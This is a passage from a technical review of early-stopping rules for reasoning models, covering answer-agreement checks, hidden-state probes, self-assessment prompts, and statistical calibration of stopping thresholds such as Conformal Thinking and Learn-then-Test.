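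Studies differ on how early Dynasor stops a trace. Yang and colleagues found that it stopped late and saved few tokens, between 7% and 16% on average for three models. Nagle and colleagues required eight matching answers instead of three, yet found that Dynasor saved many tokens and lost considerable accuracy. How strict the rule is also depends on the interval between answers. Eight matches at intervals of 32 tokens span 224 tokens of reasoning, while three matches at intervals of 128 span 256. The two groups also tested different models, so the interval may explain only part of the difference.

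Even a strict test of agreement measures whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct. Three independent guesses among four options would all match only one time in 16, but successive trial answers are far from independent because each is based on nearly the same text as the one before. If a model makes an arithmetic error early in the trace and does not return to it, every later trial answer will contain it, and the rule will count those answers as agreeing.

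A model can also settle on an answer before examining it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) includes a DeepSeek-R1 trace on a multiple-choice question about the output of a line of Python 3. From the beginning, a probe on the model's activations predicted option B, the answer that Python 2 syntax would give, and the probe's confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between Python 2 and Python 3 and changed its answer. Trial answers taken before that step would probably have agreed on B repeatedly.

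Checking at longer intervals makes the model more likely to do new work between trial answers, but uses more tokens when the first answer was right. Agreement between answers is most informative when the model has reached the same result by a different method, as in the trace where gpt-oss-20b derived 333 twice. A rule that compares only the answers cannot distinguish that case from simple repetition.

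### Probes that predict whether an answer is right

A hidden-state probe uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each token to predict the next one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate the probability that the answer a model has just reached is correct (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*).

They collected traces from six open-weight models on three mathematics sets and one set of logic puzzles, and split each trace where words such as "wait" or "double-check" signalled a new line of reasoning. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each stretch and compared it with the true answer. The researchers then saved the activations $e$ from the model's last layer at the end of each stretch, and trained a small network to turn them into a probability:

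$$p=\sigma\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(eW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2\bigr)$$

The weights $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ come from training, ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of the activations, without the first layer, often worked about as well. Running such a probe takes very little computation and no extra tokens, but training one requires questions with known answers.

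For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03 on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. AUROC was lower on the logic puzzles, at 0.67. The highest AUROC, above 0.9, came from a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but that test contained only 104 intermediate answers to 25 questions. The paper's text reports ECE below 0.1, but its results reach 0.14 on AIME.

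When the researchers tested a probe on harder questions than it was trained on, its calibration suffered more than its discrimination. On AIME, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on AIME questions, but its calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.10. The MATH probe still ranked answers fairly well, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were right, so a threshold that works on one set may be unsafe on the other. A probe moved from school arithmetic to logic puzzles also lost most of its discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.56.

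Zhang and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter model's probe to decide when to stop that model's reasoning on MATH. At a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens than in full runs, with an accuracy of 88.2% compared with 88.6%. At 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and matched the accuracy of full runs. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was less accurate, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe with a similar number of tokens. Both rules were applied to the same traces, so this is good evidence that the probe found better stopping points than a fixed count could.

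However, the test used finished traces that had already been divided into stretches, with the answers extracted. A live system would also have to detect when the model has reached an intermediate answer, and detection mistakes would reduce the benefit.

Yang and colleagues compare this probe unfavourably with DEER, noting that the probe is about 80% accurate on MATH-500, while 95% of DEER's early exits there are right. These percentages aren't comparable, because the probe's is the share of all intermediate answers that it classifies correctly, while DEER's is the share of right answers among only those it accepted. Any rule that accepts mostly easy questions will score high on DEER's measure. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of the probe. About 77% of the 8-billion-parameter model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so calling every answer right would score nearly as well. AUROC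 does not have this problem, and the probe's AUROC of 0.84 shows that it does separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model's activations carry some information about whether its answer will be right even before the answer appears. Zhang and colleagues used activations from different points in a stretch of reasoning to predict whether the coming answer would be right. The predictions improved quickly over the first 10% of the stretch, changed little in the middle, and improved again near the end. The early information may mainly reflect how hard the question is for the model. The late improvement is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it depends on the particular answer the model is about to give.

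### Probes that predict the model's own final answer

Other researchers train probes to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct. The training labels come from the model's own finished traces, so training doesn't require the correct answers.

The difference shows up in when an ideal probe of each kind would stop. Suppose the right answer is 40, and the last trial answer in each row is also the model's final answer:

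| Successive trial answers | Ideal probe for correctness | Ideal probe for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 40, 40, 40 | Stops at the first 40 (right) | Stops at the first 40 (right) |
| 12, 40, 36, 36 | Stops at 40 (right) | Stops at the first 36 (wrong) |
| 12, 36, 36, 36 | Never stops early | Stops at the first 36 (wrong) |

A perfect correctness probe can stop a trace at a correct answer that the model would have later abandoned, but it saves no tokens on traces that never reach one. A perfect final-answer probe saves tokens on every trace that settles on its final answer before the end, with the same accuracy as full runs. Because it also reproduces their mistakes, its confidence doesn't indicate whether the answer is trustworthy.

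Boppana and colleagues trained final-answer probes on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. Both are much larger than most models in this research. A probe that read the activations at a single token did little better than chance. An attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the activations across the trace so far and learns which tokens to weight more heavily, worked better. During training, they cut the traces at random points so that the probe would work at any length. The probe outputs a probability for each of the four options in a multiple-choice question.

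Their main test used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance with 68% fewer tokens. This percentage is relative to the original score, so a model that got 90% right would fall to about 87%. On the harder GPQA questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of performance, with 50% fewer tokens. The researchers had trained the probe only on MMLU questions, so this result shows that it can transfer to harder material in the same format.

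Many of the MMLU questions hardly required reasoning from a model of this size. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at the first step and never fell below that level. On such questions, much of the saving comes from detecting that the model already has the answer, which is easier than choosing when to stop partway through a long derivation. The savings may also be smaller for small models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

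In this test, the probe also supplied the answer, instead of the model. The method as tested therefore works only with a fixed list of options, and the user receives a letter with no explanation. A developer could instead use the probe's confidence to decide when to insert the end-of-thinking marker, then let the model write its own answer.

The same traces suggest a drawback of waiting for words like "Wait" before checking confidence. The 215 traces where the probe was confident throughout had 0.015 reconsiderations per step, as identified by another language model, compared with 0.033 in the others. A rule that checks only at reconsiderations therefore has about half as many chances per step to stop in the traces where the model was surest from the start. A probe avoids this problem because it can be read at every token.

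TERMINATOR, the method of Nagle and colleagues, does so, and it also works for answers of any form. Its classifier predicts whether the model's final answer has already appeared in the trace. To build the training labels, the researchers had a reasoning model extract the final answer from each finished response, find the passage in the trace that first derived it, and check that the passage contained it. Simple text matching had given too many false positives, because the same number or expression can occur earlier for unrelated reasons. The researchers labeled every token before the answer 0 and every token from that point on 1.

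The classifier is larger than Zhang and colleagues' probe. It consists of a copy of the model's last transformer layer, which takes the earlier trace into account, followed by a small component that outputs the prediction. During a live run, the software ends the reasoning when a majority of the ten most recent predictions are 1, so a single mistaken prediction can't stop the trace on its own. The vote also removes the need to tune a threshold for each set of questions, although the majority requirement is itself a fixed threshold.

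Nagle and colleagues tested TERMINATOR on four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and programming questions. It shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average. On a sample of MATH-500 questions, the classifier slowed token generation by 10.8% for Qwen3-8B and 7.5% for Qwen3-14B, but the shorter traces still reduced the average time per question, from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds for Qwen3-8B. The researchers ran one question at a time in this test, so the overhead could differ on a busy server.

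Training data had a large effect on the savings. When Nagle and colleagues trained the classifier on only one subject, it tended to stop later on others. One trained only on programming left GPQA traces at 96% of their original length. Stopping late is relatively safe, since the model saves less but keeps its reasoning. A correctness probe that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions does more harm because it stops the model at wrong answers.

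### Asking whether the reasoning is enough

The last family of methods asks a language model in words whether the reasoning can stop. FlashThink gives a second model the problem, the trace so far and a prompt with this question. It repeats the check after each chunk of the trace and ends the reasoning at the first yes. The check requires only text and works for answers in any format, but the second model has to process a growing trace. If a trace reaches 8,000 tokens in 16 equal chunks, the second model processes 68,000 trace tokens in total, unless the software stores its computation for earlier chunks. Processing existing tokens takes much less compute than generating new ones, but the compute for this many tokens is not negligible.

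Another option is to ask the reasoning model for its confidence. Tan and colleagues describe a prompt that has the model pick one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They tested this prompt and FlashThink before the model had done any reasoning, to see whether either could identify questions that needed none. FlashThink never skipped the reasoning. With the confidence prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model gave its highest rating on 54.5% of GPQA questions, and skipping the reasoning on those questions reduced accuracy from 47.5% to 29.3%. This shows that a model can report near certainty before it has reasoned about a question, though its confidence might become more accurate once there is some reasoning to assess.

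DTSR, the method of Xiang and colleagues, has the model rate its reasoning instead of its answer. The software checks the trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and at phrases beginning with "But", as long as the model has written at least 64 tokens since the last check. At each check, the software places the question and the trace in a separate prompt, and the same model scores from 0 to 100 how sufficient the reasoning is for reaching an answer. The software ends the reasoning only at a score of 100. The published pseudocode requires a score above 100, which is impossible, but in the worked example the model scored its reasoning 75 at the first check and the software stopped at the fourth, when the score was 100.

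On three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, DTSR reduced output length by 28.9% to 34.9% and changed average accuracy by −0.9 to +0.4 percentage points. Lower thresholds reduced accuracy on MATH-500, which suggests that scores below 100 are not precise enough to use as probabilities. In practice, the 0-to-100 scale is binary, with 100 meaning yes and any lower score meaning no.

Xiang and colleagues argue that a model assesses its reasoning better when the trace appears in a separate prompt, as if someone else had written it. They compared this with asking for the assessment inside the trace itself. On MATH-500, the separate prompt gave 95.0% accuracy with 2,247 tokens, and asking inside the trace gave 94.2% with 3,254. The accuracy gap is about four questions out of 500, which chance could explain. The difference in length is more convincing. The model was slower to give the top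 score when asked inside the trace.

Using a separate prompt probably makes the model process the whole trace again at each check. Software normally stores the computation for text that a model has already read, but the stored results for the trace depend on the text before it, which the new prompt changes. Even so, DTSR reduced the average time per question on MATH-500 from 3.1 to 1.9 seconds. The 64-token minimum between checks helps by avoiding repeated checks when several reflection words occur close together. Longer gaps made the model continue past good stopping points, while shorter ones increased the time spent on checking.

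DTSR's clearest advantage over trial-answer methods is on tasks with long answers. It can check whether the model is ready to write a program without generating one, and it cut output on a set of programming problems by more than half with a small loss of accuracy. It could also apply to open-ended questions, where two good answers rarely match word for word, but Xiang and colleagues give only a worked example of that use, so its reliability there is unknown.

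### Choosing between the signals

Tan and colleagues compared several of these signals on the same questions, again measuring them before the model began reasoning. Signals from probabilities and activations usually had a higher AUROC than those from text, but none was best across every model and set of questions. The 2025 AIME results appear to rest on only 15 questions, since accuracy changes in steps of 6.7 points. The comparison of accuracy and token savings is also biased towards the internal signals, because the researchers picked the best thresholds for them by hand after seeing the results. The AUROC comparison is fairer because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

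Results from before reasoning begins are weak evidence of how usefully a signal changes within a trace, and the mid-trace studies use different models, questions and measures of compute. The evidence therefore doesn't support a single ranking. The choice of signal depends first on the developer's access to the model, then on how long the answers are and whether labelled examples are available. When answers are short and token probabilities are available, trial-answer confidence is the easiest signal to set up, but the Qwen3 results are a reason to combine it with a second condition. A developer who can train on activations avoids generating trial answers, but has to retrain for each model and probably for each new kind of question.

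| Method | Signal | Condition for stopping | What the signal tracks | Access | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | Geometric mean of token probabilities in a trial answer | Above 0.95 | Confidence in the current answer | Token probabilities | A trial answer at each "Wait" |
| EAT | Entropy of the token after the end-of-thinking marker | Signal crosses a set level | Uncertainty about the start of the answer | Token probabilities | Processing the marker at each check |
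| Dynasor, Answer Convergence | Match between successive trial answers | Several matches in a row | Stability of the answer | Text | Repeated trial answers and a delay |
| Correctness probe (Zhang and colleagues) | Probability computed from last-layer activations | Above a threshold such as 0.85 | Whether the current answer is right | Activations | Training with known answers |
| Attention probe (Boppana and colleagues) | Probability of each answer option | Above a threshold such as 95% | The model's own final choice | Activations | Training on finished traces; fixed options only |
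| TERMINATOR | Prediction at each token that the final answer has appeared | Majority of the last ten predictions | Arrival of the model's own final answer | Activations | An added layer that slows generation by 7.5% to 10.8% |
| FlashThink | Yes or no from a second model | First yes | Judged sufficiency of the reasoning | Text | A second model that reads the trace at each check |
| DTSR | Score from 0 to 100 by the same model | Score of 100 | Judged sufficiency of the reasoning | Text | Reading the whole trace again at each check |

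## Setting the threshold and limiting the error rate

To use a confidence signal as a stopping rule, a developer must choose the value at which reasoning ends. Published values are a poor guide because the same value can produce very different error rates with another signal, model or set of questions. A single upper threshold also does not stop a trace whose confidence never reaches it, so the trace can run to the token limit.

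### Why one cutoff does not carry over

Different signals have different scales. DEER's threshold of 0.95 applies to an average token probability, while EAT's applies to the variance of its entropy reading, and reasoning ends when the variance falls below it. When Hosseini and colleagues tried several values for EAT on 20 AIME questions, a threshold of 0.1 gave 20% accuracy with about 2,000 tokens per trace, and 0.00001 gave 70% with about 10,400. Neither value can be read as a probability of error. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) calculated the threshold that each of several signals needs for a given error rate. The thresholds differed widely, and no signal was the most efficient at every error rate.

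The same signal and cutoff can also affect accuracy differently on different sets of questions. Hosseini and colleagues ran DEER in its published configuration on Qwen3-14B, and it reduced accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 9.2 points on GPQA. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it reduced accuracy by 0.4 points on GPQA and 3.2 points on MATH-500. A developer therefore can't assume that the same set of questions will be riskier for every model.

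Low confidence is even harder to interpret than high confidence, because the model may be stuck or may still be exploring and later recover. Hosseini and colleagues found that average confidence rises over time even in traces that end wrong, so right and wrong traces look more alike late than early on. Some hopeless traces never reach the upper threshold and run to the limit, while others eventually cross it and stop at a wrong answer.

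### CoDE-Stop and unstable traces

Like DEER, CoDE-Stop (Hosseini et al.) gets a trial answer and its confidence $c_k$ at each "Wait", and ends the reasoning if the confidence is high enough. It also ends the reasoning if the trace has shown too much instability so far.

The confidence threshold rises over the first checkpoints:

$$r_k=\min\left(r_{\max},\ r_{\min}+\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{m}\,k\right)$$

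Hosseini and colleagues set $r_{\min}=0.90$, $r_{\max}=0.95$ and $m=2$, so the threshold is 0.925 at the first checkpoint and 0.95, the same as DEER's, from the second onward.

A checkpoint counts as unstable if $2c_i-c_{i-1}<0.55$. The left side equals $c_i+(c_i-c_{i-1})$, which is the confidence the next checkpoint would have if confidence changed by the same amount again. A confidence of 0.50 that has risen from 0.40 does not count as unstable, because the projected value is 0.60, but a confidence of 0.60 that has fallen from 0.70 does, because the projected value is 0.50.

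The software then adds up the unstable checkpoints, giving more weight to early ones. If checkpoint $i$ comes after $T_i$ tokens, the score at checkpoint $k$ is

$$D_k=\sum_{i\le k,\ i\text{ unstable}}\left(1+\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right)$$

and the trace ends when $D_k$ reaches a limit $\tau$. For Qwen3-4B, the limit is 2 on MATH-500 and 5.3 on AIME.

Suppose a trace has these first three checkpoints, and the first counts as stable because there is no earlier value to compare it with:

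| Checkpoint | Tokens so far | Confidence | $2c_i-c_{i-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.70 | none |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

At checkpoint 2, the confidence of 0.60 is below 0.95, so the trace does not stop for high confidence. The projected value of 0.50 is below 0.55, so the checkpoint is unstable. Its weight is $1+\ln(2{,}000/2{,}000)=1$, and the score is 1.

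At checkpoint 3, the projected value is again 0.50, so this checkpoint is unstable and adds 1 to the score. The trace is now twice as long as it was at checkpoint 2, which raises checkpoint 2's weight to $1+\ln 2=1.69$. The total score is 2.69, which ends the trace on MATH-500 but not on AIME.

The weight of an old unstable checkpoint keeps growing as the trace gets longer, even if every later checkpoint is stable. In this example, checkpoint 2 alone would bring the score to 2 once the trace reached roughly 5,400 tokens, about 2.7 times its length here. The score therefore measures length as well as instability. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights to sum to 1, which removes the effect of length, almost all the token savings disappeared. On GSM8K, where the limit for Qwen3-4B is 0.9, a single unstable checkpoint is enough to end a trace.

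Hosseini and colleagues chose the limit $\tau$ on 40 questions from another mathematics competition and scaled it by the average number of checkpoints in each test set. If a share $p$ of $K$ evenly spaced checkpoints is unstable, the expected score is about $2pK$, so longer traces need a proportionally higher limit. The scaled limits gave accuracy within 1.9 points of that from limits tuned separately on each set, but they still have to be set for each model. By the same formula, the AIME limits correspond to about 18% unstable checkpoints for Qwen3-4B and 46% for the distilled DeepSeek model.

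Across four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, CoDE-Stop used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full runs, and average accuracy fell by 1.5 to 5.2 points, with the largest loss accompanying the largest saving. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 65.2% to 54.2%. Most of the saving comes from the upper threshold, which DEER also has. Compared with DEER, CoDE-Stop used 4% to 8% fewer tokens, including those in trial answers, and was 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate. However, Hosseini and colleagues report that, at matched accuracy, CoDE-Stop used fewer tokens on wrong traces than DEER.

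In one of their examples, the trace falls into the kind of loop the instability score can detect. The problem is to find the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, then add its thousands digit to the number formed by its last three digits. The trace ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens and repeated the phrase "But let me check if" 239 times. It kept returning to 5694, which is the correct number, and only the sum of 5 and 694 remained. CoDE-Stop makes the model answer whichever condition ends the trace, so stopping a loop like this one could recover a correct answer as well as save tokens.

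CoDE-Stop's settings come from a search for a good balance between accuracy and token use. The method does not limit the error rate on new questions.

### Upper and lower thresholds in Conformal Thinking

In Conformal Thinking, the developer chooses an acceptable error rate, and the software finds thresholds that meet it on labelled questions. The upper threshold $\lambda_+$ ends a trace when the signal is high. The lower threshold $\lambda_-$ ends it when the signal is too low for the number of tokens already used, and the system then abstains.

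A fixed lower threshold would not work well, because confidence is normally low at the start and a stuck trace may never fall further. Wang and colleagues therefore make the lower threshold rise with the number of tokens $\omega_t$, within a total budget $B$:

$$\lambda_-(t)=l+\frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega_t-sB)}}$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values the threshold can take, $c$ sets how steeply it rises, and $s$ sets when it rises. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, $l=0$, $u=0.95$, $s=0.5$ and $c=0.00025$, the required confidence is about 0.11 at 8,000 tokens, 0.48 at 16,000 and 0.84 at 24,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.60 would end at the first checkpoint after about 18,200 tokens.

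Each threshold has its own loss function. Let $f_k$ be the trial answer at checkpoint $k$, $y^*$ the right answer and $T$ the last checkpoint in the budget. For a trace that ends at checkpoint $t$, the losses are

$$\ell^+=\mathbf{1}[\text{ended by }\lambda_+]\cdot\mathbf{1}[f_t\neq y^*]$$

$$\ell^-=\mathbf{1}[\text{ended by }\lambda_-]\cdot\frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f_k=y^*]$$

The upper loss is 1 for a confident stop at a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The lower loss is the share of checkpoints, from the current one onward, at which the model would have had the right answer. For example, if a trace ends at checkpoint 7 of 10 and the answers at checkpoints 7 to 10 would have been wrong, wrong, right and right, the lower loss is 0.5.

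This lower loss can understate the harm. If the model would have reached the right answer only at checkpoint 10, the loss is 0.25, even though the early stop made the model miss a question that the full run would have answered correctly. If every mistaken stop were like this one, a 5% limit on the average loss would allow mistaken stops on 20% of all questions.

To set the thresholds, the software computes the average loss on $n$ labelled questions for each candidate. That average may be low by luck, so it adds a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can be from its true value:

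$$\text{adjusted loss}=\text{average loss}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong about the limit. A candidate qualifies if its adjusted loss is within the limit. Among the candidates that qualify, the software picks the one that wastes the fewest checkpoints, either after the first right answer or on wrong answers before giving up.

Wang and colleagues tested the procedure with Qwen3-8B on AIME questions, using 50 for calibration and repeating the test over 40 random splits. Many splits exceeded the chosen error limit on the remaining questions when the margin was left out, but including it kept the error rate below the limit. With only 50 calibration questions, the margin for 95% assurance is 0.17, so no threshold could qualify for a 10% limit, even if it produced no errors.

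The lower threshold is more useful when more of the questions are unsolvable for the model. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions so that the ratio of solvable to unsolvable ones was 3 to 1, 1 to 1 or 1 to 3. When most questions were solvable, the upper threshold provided most of the savings. With more unsolvable questions, many traces ran to the limit under the upper threshold alone, and adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy. Traces for solvable questions mostly stopped at the upper threshold, and those for unsolvable questions mostly stopped at the lower one.

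The procedure can also select between signals. For Qwen3-8B, it consistently selected a hidden-state probe that the researchers trained on AIME questions from 1983 to 2024. Their AIME test set covers 1983 to 2025, so the probe's training data probably included many of the test questions. This overlap could explain part of the probe's advantage.

The guarantee assumes that the true average loss changes in only one direction as a threshold rises. This is plausible but not certain, because raising the upper threshold can delay a stop until the model has abandoned a right answer. Checking many signals and thresholds also makes it more likely that one will qualify by luck. Wang and colleagues note that a developer can widen the margin to allow for this, but they did not do so in their experiments.

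### Learn-then-Test with 200 questions

Learn-then-Test, a general method (Angelopoulos et al., 2025), avoids the first of these assumptions and explicitly accounts for the search over thresholds. It treats each candidate threshold as unsafe until the labelled questions make that implausible. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) combines it with an exact binomial test, which needs a much smaller safety margin than Hoeffding's inequality when each question either counts as an error or doesn't.

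Suppose a developer has 200 calibration questions and wants 95% assurance that the error rate is at most 10%. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the expected number of errors would be 20. The chances of seeing 12 or fewer, and 13 or fewer, are

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(200,0.1)\le 12]\approx 0.032$$

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(200,0.1)\le 13]\approx 0.057$$

A threshold can produce at most 12 errors and still pass, because 12 or fewer would occur less than 5% of the time if the true error rate were 10% or higher. The observed error rate therefore has to be 6% or lower to support a limit of 10%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin would be 0.087, and the developer could accept only two errors.

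The developer has to fix the order of the candidates before looking at the labels, from the most cautious to the least, and stop testing at the first failure:

| Threshold | Errors in 200 questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | Passes |
| 0.97 | 8 | Passes |
| 0.95 | 11 | Passes |
| 0.93 | 14 | Fails, and testing ends |
| 0.90 | 12 | Not tested |

The developer can use 0.95 but not 0.90, even though 0.90 produced only 12 errors. Testing the thresholds in this order limits the chance of approving any unsafe one to 5%, however many are on the list. This is because the procedure would first have to approve the earliest unsafe threshold, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

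At a 5% error limit, Dong and colleagues' learned stopping rule saved an average of 22.7% of tokens with the exact test, but only 0.9% with Hoeffding's inequality. Even with the exact test, a threshold that makes no errors can pass at a 5% limit and 95% assurance only if there are at least 59 calibration questions, because $0.95^n$ first falls below 0.05 at $n = 59$.

The 95% refers to the calibration set, not to any single answer. If many developers each drew their own 200 questions and followed this procedure, at most 5% would get a threshold whose true error rate exceeded 10%.

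### Errors among all questions and errors among stops

A limit on the error rate also depends on what counts as an error and which questions are in the denominator. The upper loss in Conformal Thinking is an average over all questions, including those that never stop early. Suppose a rule handles 1,000 questions and stops 200 of them early. It gives wrong answers to 50 of those 200, and full runs would have answered 20 of the 50 correctly:

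| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early and wrong, among all questions | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Premature exits, among all questions | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Wrong, among early stops | 50 / 200 | 25% |

This rule meets a 5% limit on the upper loss, yet one in four of its early answers is wrong. In general, if the limit is $\epsilon$ and a share $q$ of questions stops early, the error rate among those questions can be as high as $\epsilon/q$. Anyone who takes the 5% to be the chance that an early answer is wrong will trust those answers far too much.

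Adding a lower threshold can move the two rates in opposite directions. Suppose it ends 10 of the 50 wrong traces and 90 of the 150 right ones before they reach the upper threshold. The share of all questions that are stopped at the upper threshold and wrong falls from 5% to 4%, but the error rate among those stops rises from 25% to 40%. Wang and colleagues warn that a badly working lower threshold can break the upper threshold's guarantee in this way. Their warning applies to the error rate among stops, but not to the loss they define, which is averaged over all questions, because the lower threshold can only remove wrong stops from that count.

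A developer can limit the error rate among stops directly by calibrating only on answers that pass the threshold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) does this for tasks such as extracting names from text, answering short questions and producing structured data, though not for reasoning traces. This approach needs many more labelled questions. If reasoning stops early on a fifth of 200 calibration questions, only 40 remain for the test. At a 10% limit with 95% assurance, the threshold then passes the exact test only if all 40 answers are correct. Even one error is too many, because the chance of one or fewer errors in 40 is 8% when the true rate is 10%, which is above the 5% allowed.

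Some limits are impossible to meet without withholding answers. Let $\mu$ be the error rate when the model answers every question, and suppose the system answers only a share $p$ of them, with an error rate of at most $\alpha$. In the best case, every withheld answer would have been wrong, so $\mu\le\alpha p+(1-p)$. The share withheld must therefore be at least

$$1-p\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

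Kotte recommends calculating, before any calibration, the minimum share of answers a system must withhold to reach a target error rate. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answered 61.1% of GPQA questions correctly after full runs. To reduce the error rate among the answers it returns to 10%, the system would have to withhold at least 32% of all its answers, even with a perfect confidence signal.

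Dong and colleagues limit the second measure in the table, the share of all questions lost to premature exits. This measure counts only errors caused by stopping early. Limiting it also limits the total drop in accuracy, which can't exceed the share of lost questions. But the limit is relative to the full run, so early answers can still be wrong as often as full-run answers are.

### When a learned rule beats a fixed budget

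A stopping rule should also shorten reasoning more than the simplest alternative, cutting every trace at the same length, does under the same error limit. Dong and colleagues compared the two on 15 combinations of four open-weight models and five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. They used Learn-then-Test to find the shortest fixed length and the learned rule with the shortest traces that each lost at most 5% of questions.

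Their learned rule takes trial answers at up to 14 points in the trace. It uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The eight measurements include the number of tokens so far, the confidence in the trial answer, how long the answer has stayed the same and how often words such as "wait" occur. In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B had to work out a person's age in ten years. Its first two trial answers were both 99, the person's present age, and it reached the correct answer, 109, after 512 tokens. A rule that stopped after two matching answers would have returned 99.

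On average, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule 22.7%. The learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more on free-form mathematics questions with the Qwen3 models, but the fixed budget saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Rules based on a single signal did worse. When Dong and colleagues calibrated four of them together, the fixed budget still saved more in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer needs a very high threshold to meet a 5% limit, so it stops few traces.

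The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro largely because full runs get 18% to 41% of the questions wrong, and cutting those traces short saves tokens without adding losses. On GPQA, full runs also get many questions wrong, but some right answers appear only after 6,000 tokens or more. A single budget has to be long enough for those late answers, so on average the learned rule saved more tokens there.

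Dong and colleagues also found that the training label matters. They trained the rule to predict whether stopping would give a wrong answer to a question that the full run would get right, so a checkpoint counts as safe if its current answer is right or if the full run ends wrong. On the mathematics questions with Qwen3, this label saved 3.6 to 9.7 points more than a label based only on whether the current answer is right. It also lets the rule stop traces that are unlikely to reach a right answer without a separate lower threshold, although the system still returns an answer to those questions.

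Which of the two is better can change with the error limit. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the lead switched at least once as the limit rose from 5% to 20%. The better choice also depends on how the developer pays for trial answers. The fixed budget beat the 14-checkpoint rule in every combination when the service charged for resending the trace at each check, at a quarter of the price of generated tokens. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest calibrating both on the developer's own questions and using the cheaper one that passes. This worked well except on a test with only 99 calibration questions, where it saved up to 11.6 points less than the better option.

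Thought Calibration, a 2025 method by Wu and colleagues, applies Learn-then-Test to hidden-state probes. Wang and colleagues describe these as final-answer probes, which can also end hopeless traces, and say that the calibration sets the prediction threshold for ending a trace. Limiting how often the early and final answers differ would also limit premature exits, since the two answers differ in every premature exit.

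Dong and colleagues tested a similar simple rule that used a linear probe on one layer of Qwen3-8B, trained to predict whether stopping is safe. It saved 14.1% of tokens on MATH-500, about the same as the fixed budget, and 18.9% on MMLU-Pro, where the fixed budget saved 31.1%. The probe was a weak predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.7, so the result does not rule out that a stronger probe would do better.

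### When new questions differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Dong and colleagues calibrated on one set of questions and applied the result to another with the same model. Both the fixed budget and the learned rule exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 such transfers.

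Most of the failures occurred when the calibration questions needed shorter traces than the new ones. With Qwen3-8B, a budget calibrated on GSM8K lost 22.6% of MATH-500 questions, and the learned rule lost 21.6%. Transfers in the opposite direction were usually safe but wasteful. The fixed budget saved 6.7% of tokens on average, compared with 24.3% for one calibrated on the new questions. The learned rule was no more robust than the budget, even though it takes measurements from each trace.

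Other tests on questions that differed from the calibration set gave mixed results. Kotte found that thresholds calibrated on one dataset exceeded the error limit in 14 of 16 transfers to another. Wang and colleagues found that calibrating on short traces and testing on long ones weakened the lower threshold most, because its shape depends on trace length. However, their error rates stayed within the limit when they transferred thresholds between AIME and GPQA. The large Hoeffding margin may explain this, since it makes the threshold cautious enough to tolerate some change in the questions.

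In Dong and colleagues' tests, recalibrating on the new questions fixed the problem, with average losses of at most 3.6%. To find out when recalibration is needed, they suggest regularly running both the stopping rule and full reasoning on a labelled sample of incoming questions. If the rule loses more questions than the limit allows, the developer recalibrates.

### Stopping without a calibration set

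Lee, Han and Kim (October 2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, proposed a rule called CES that needs no labelled questions. CES compares the signal with its recent values, so the developer doesn't have to choose an absolute level for each model or task.

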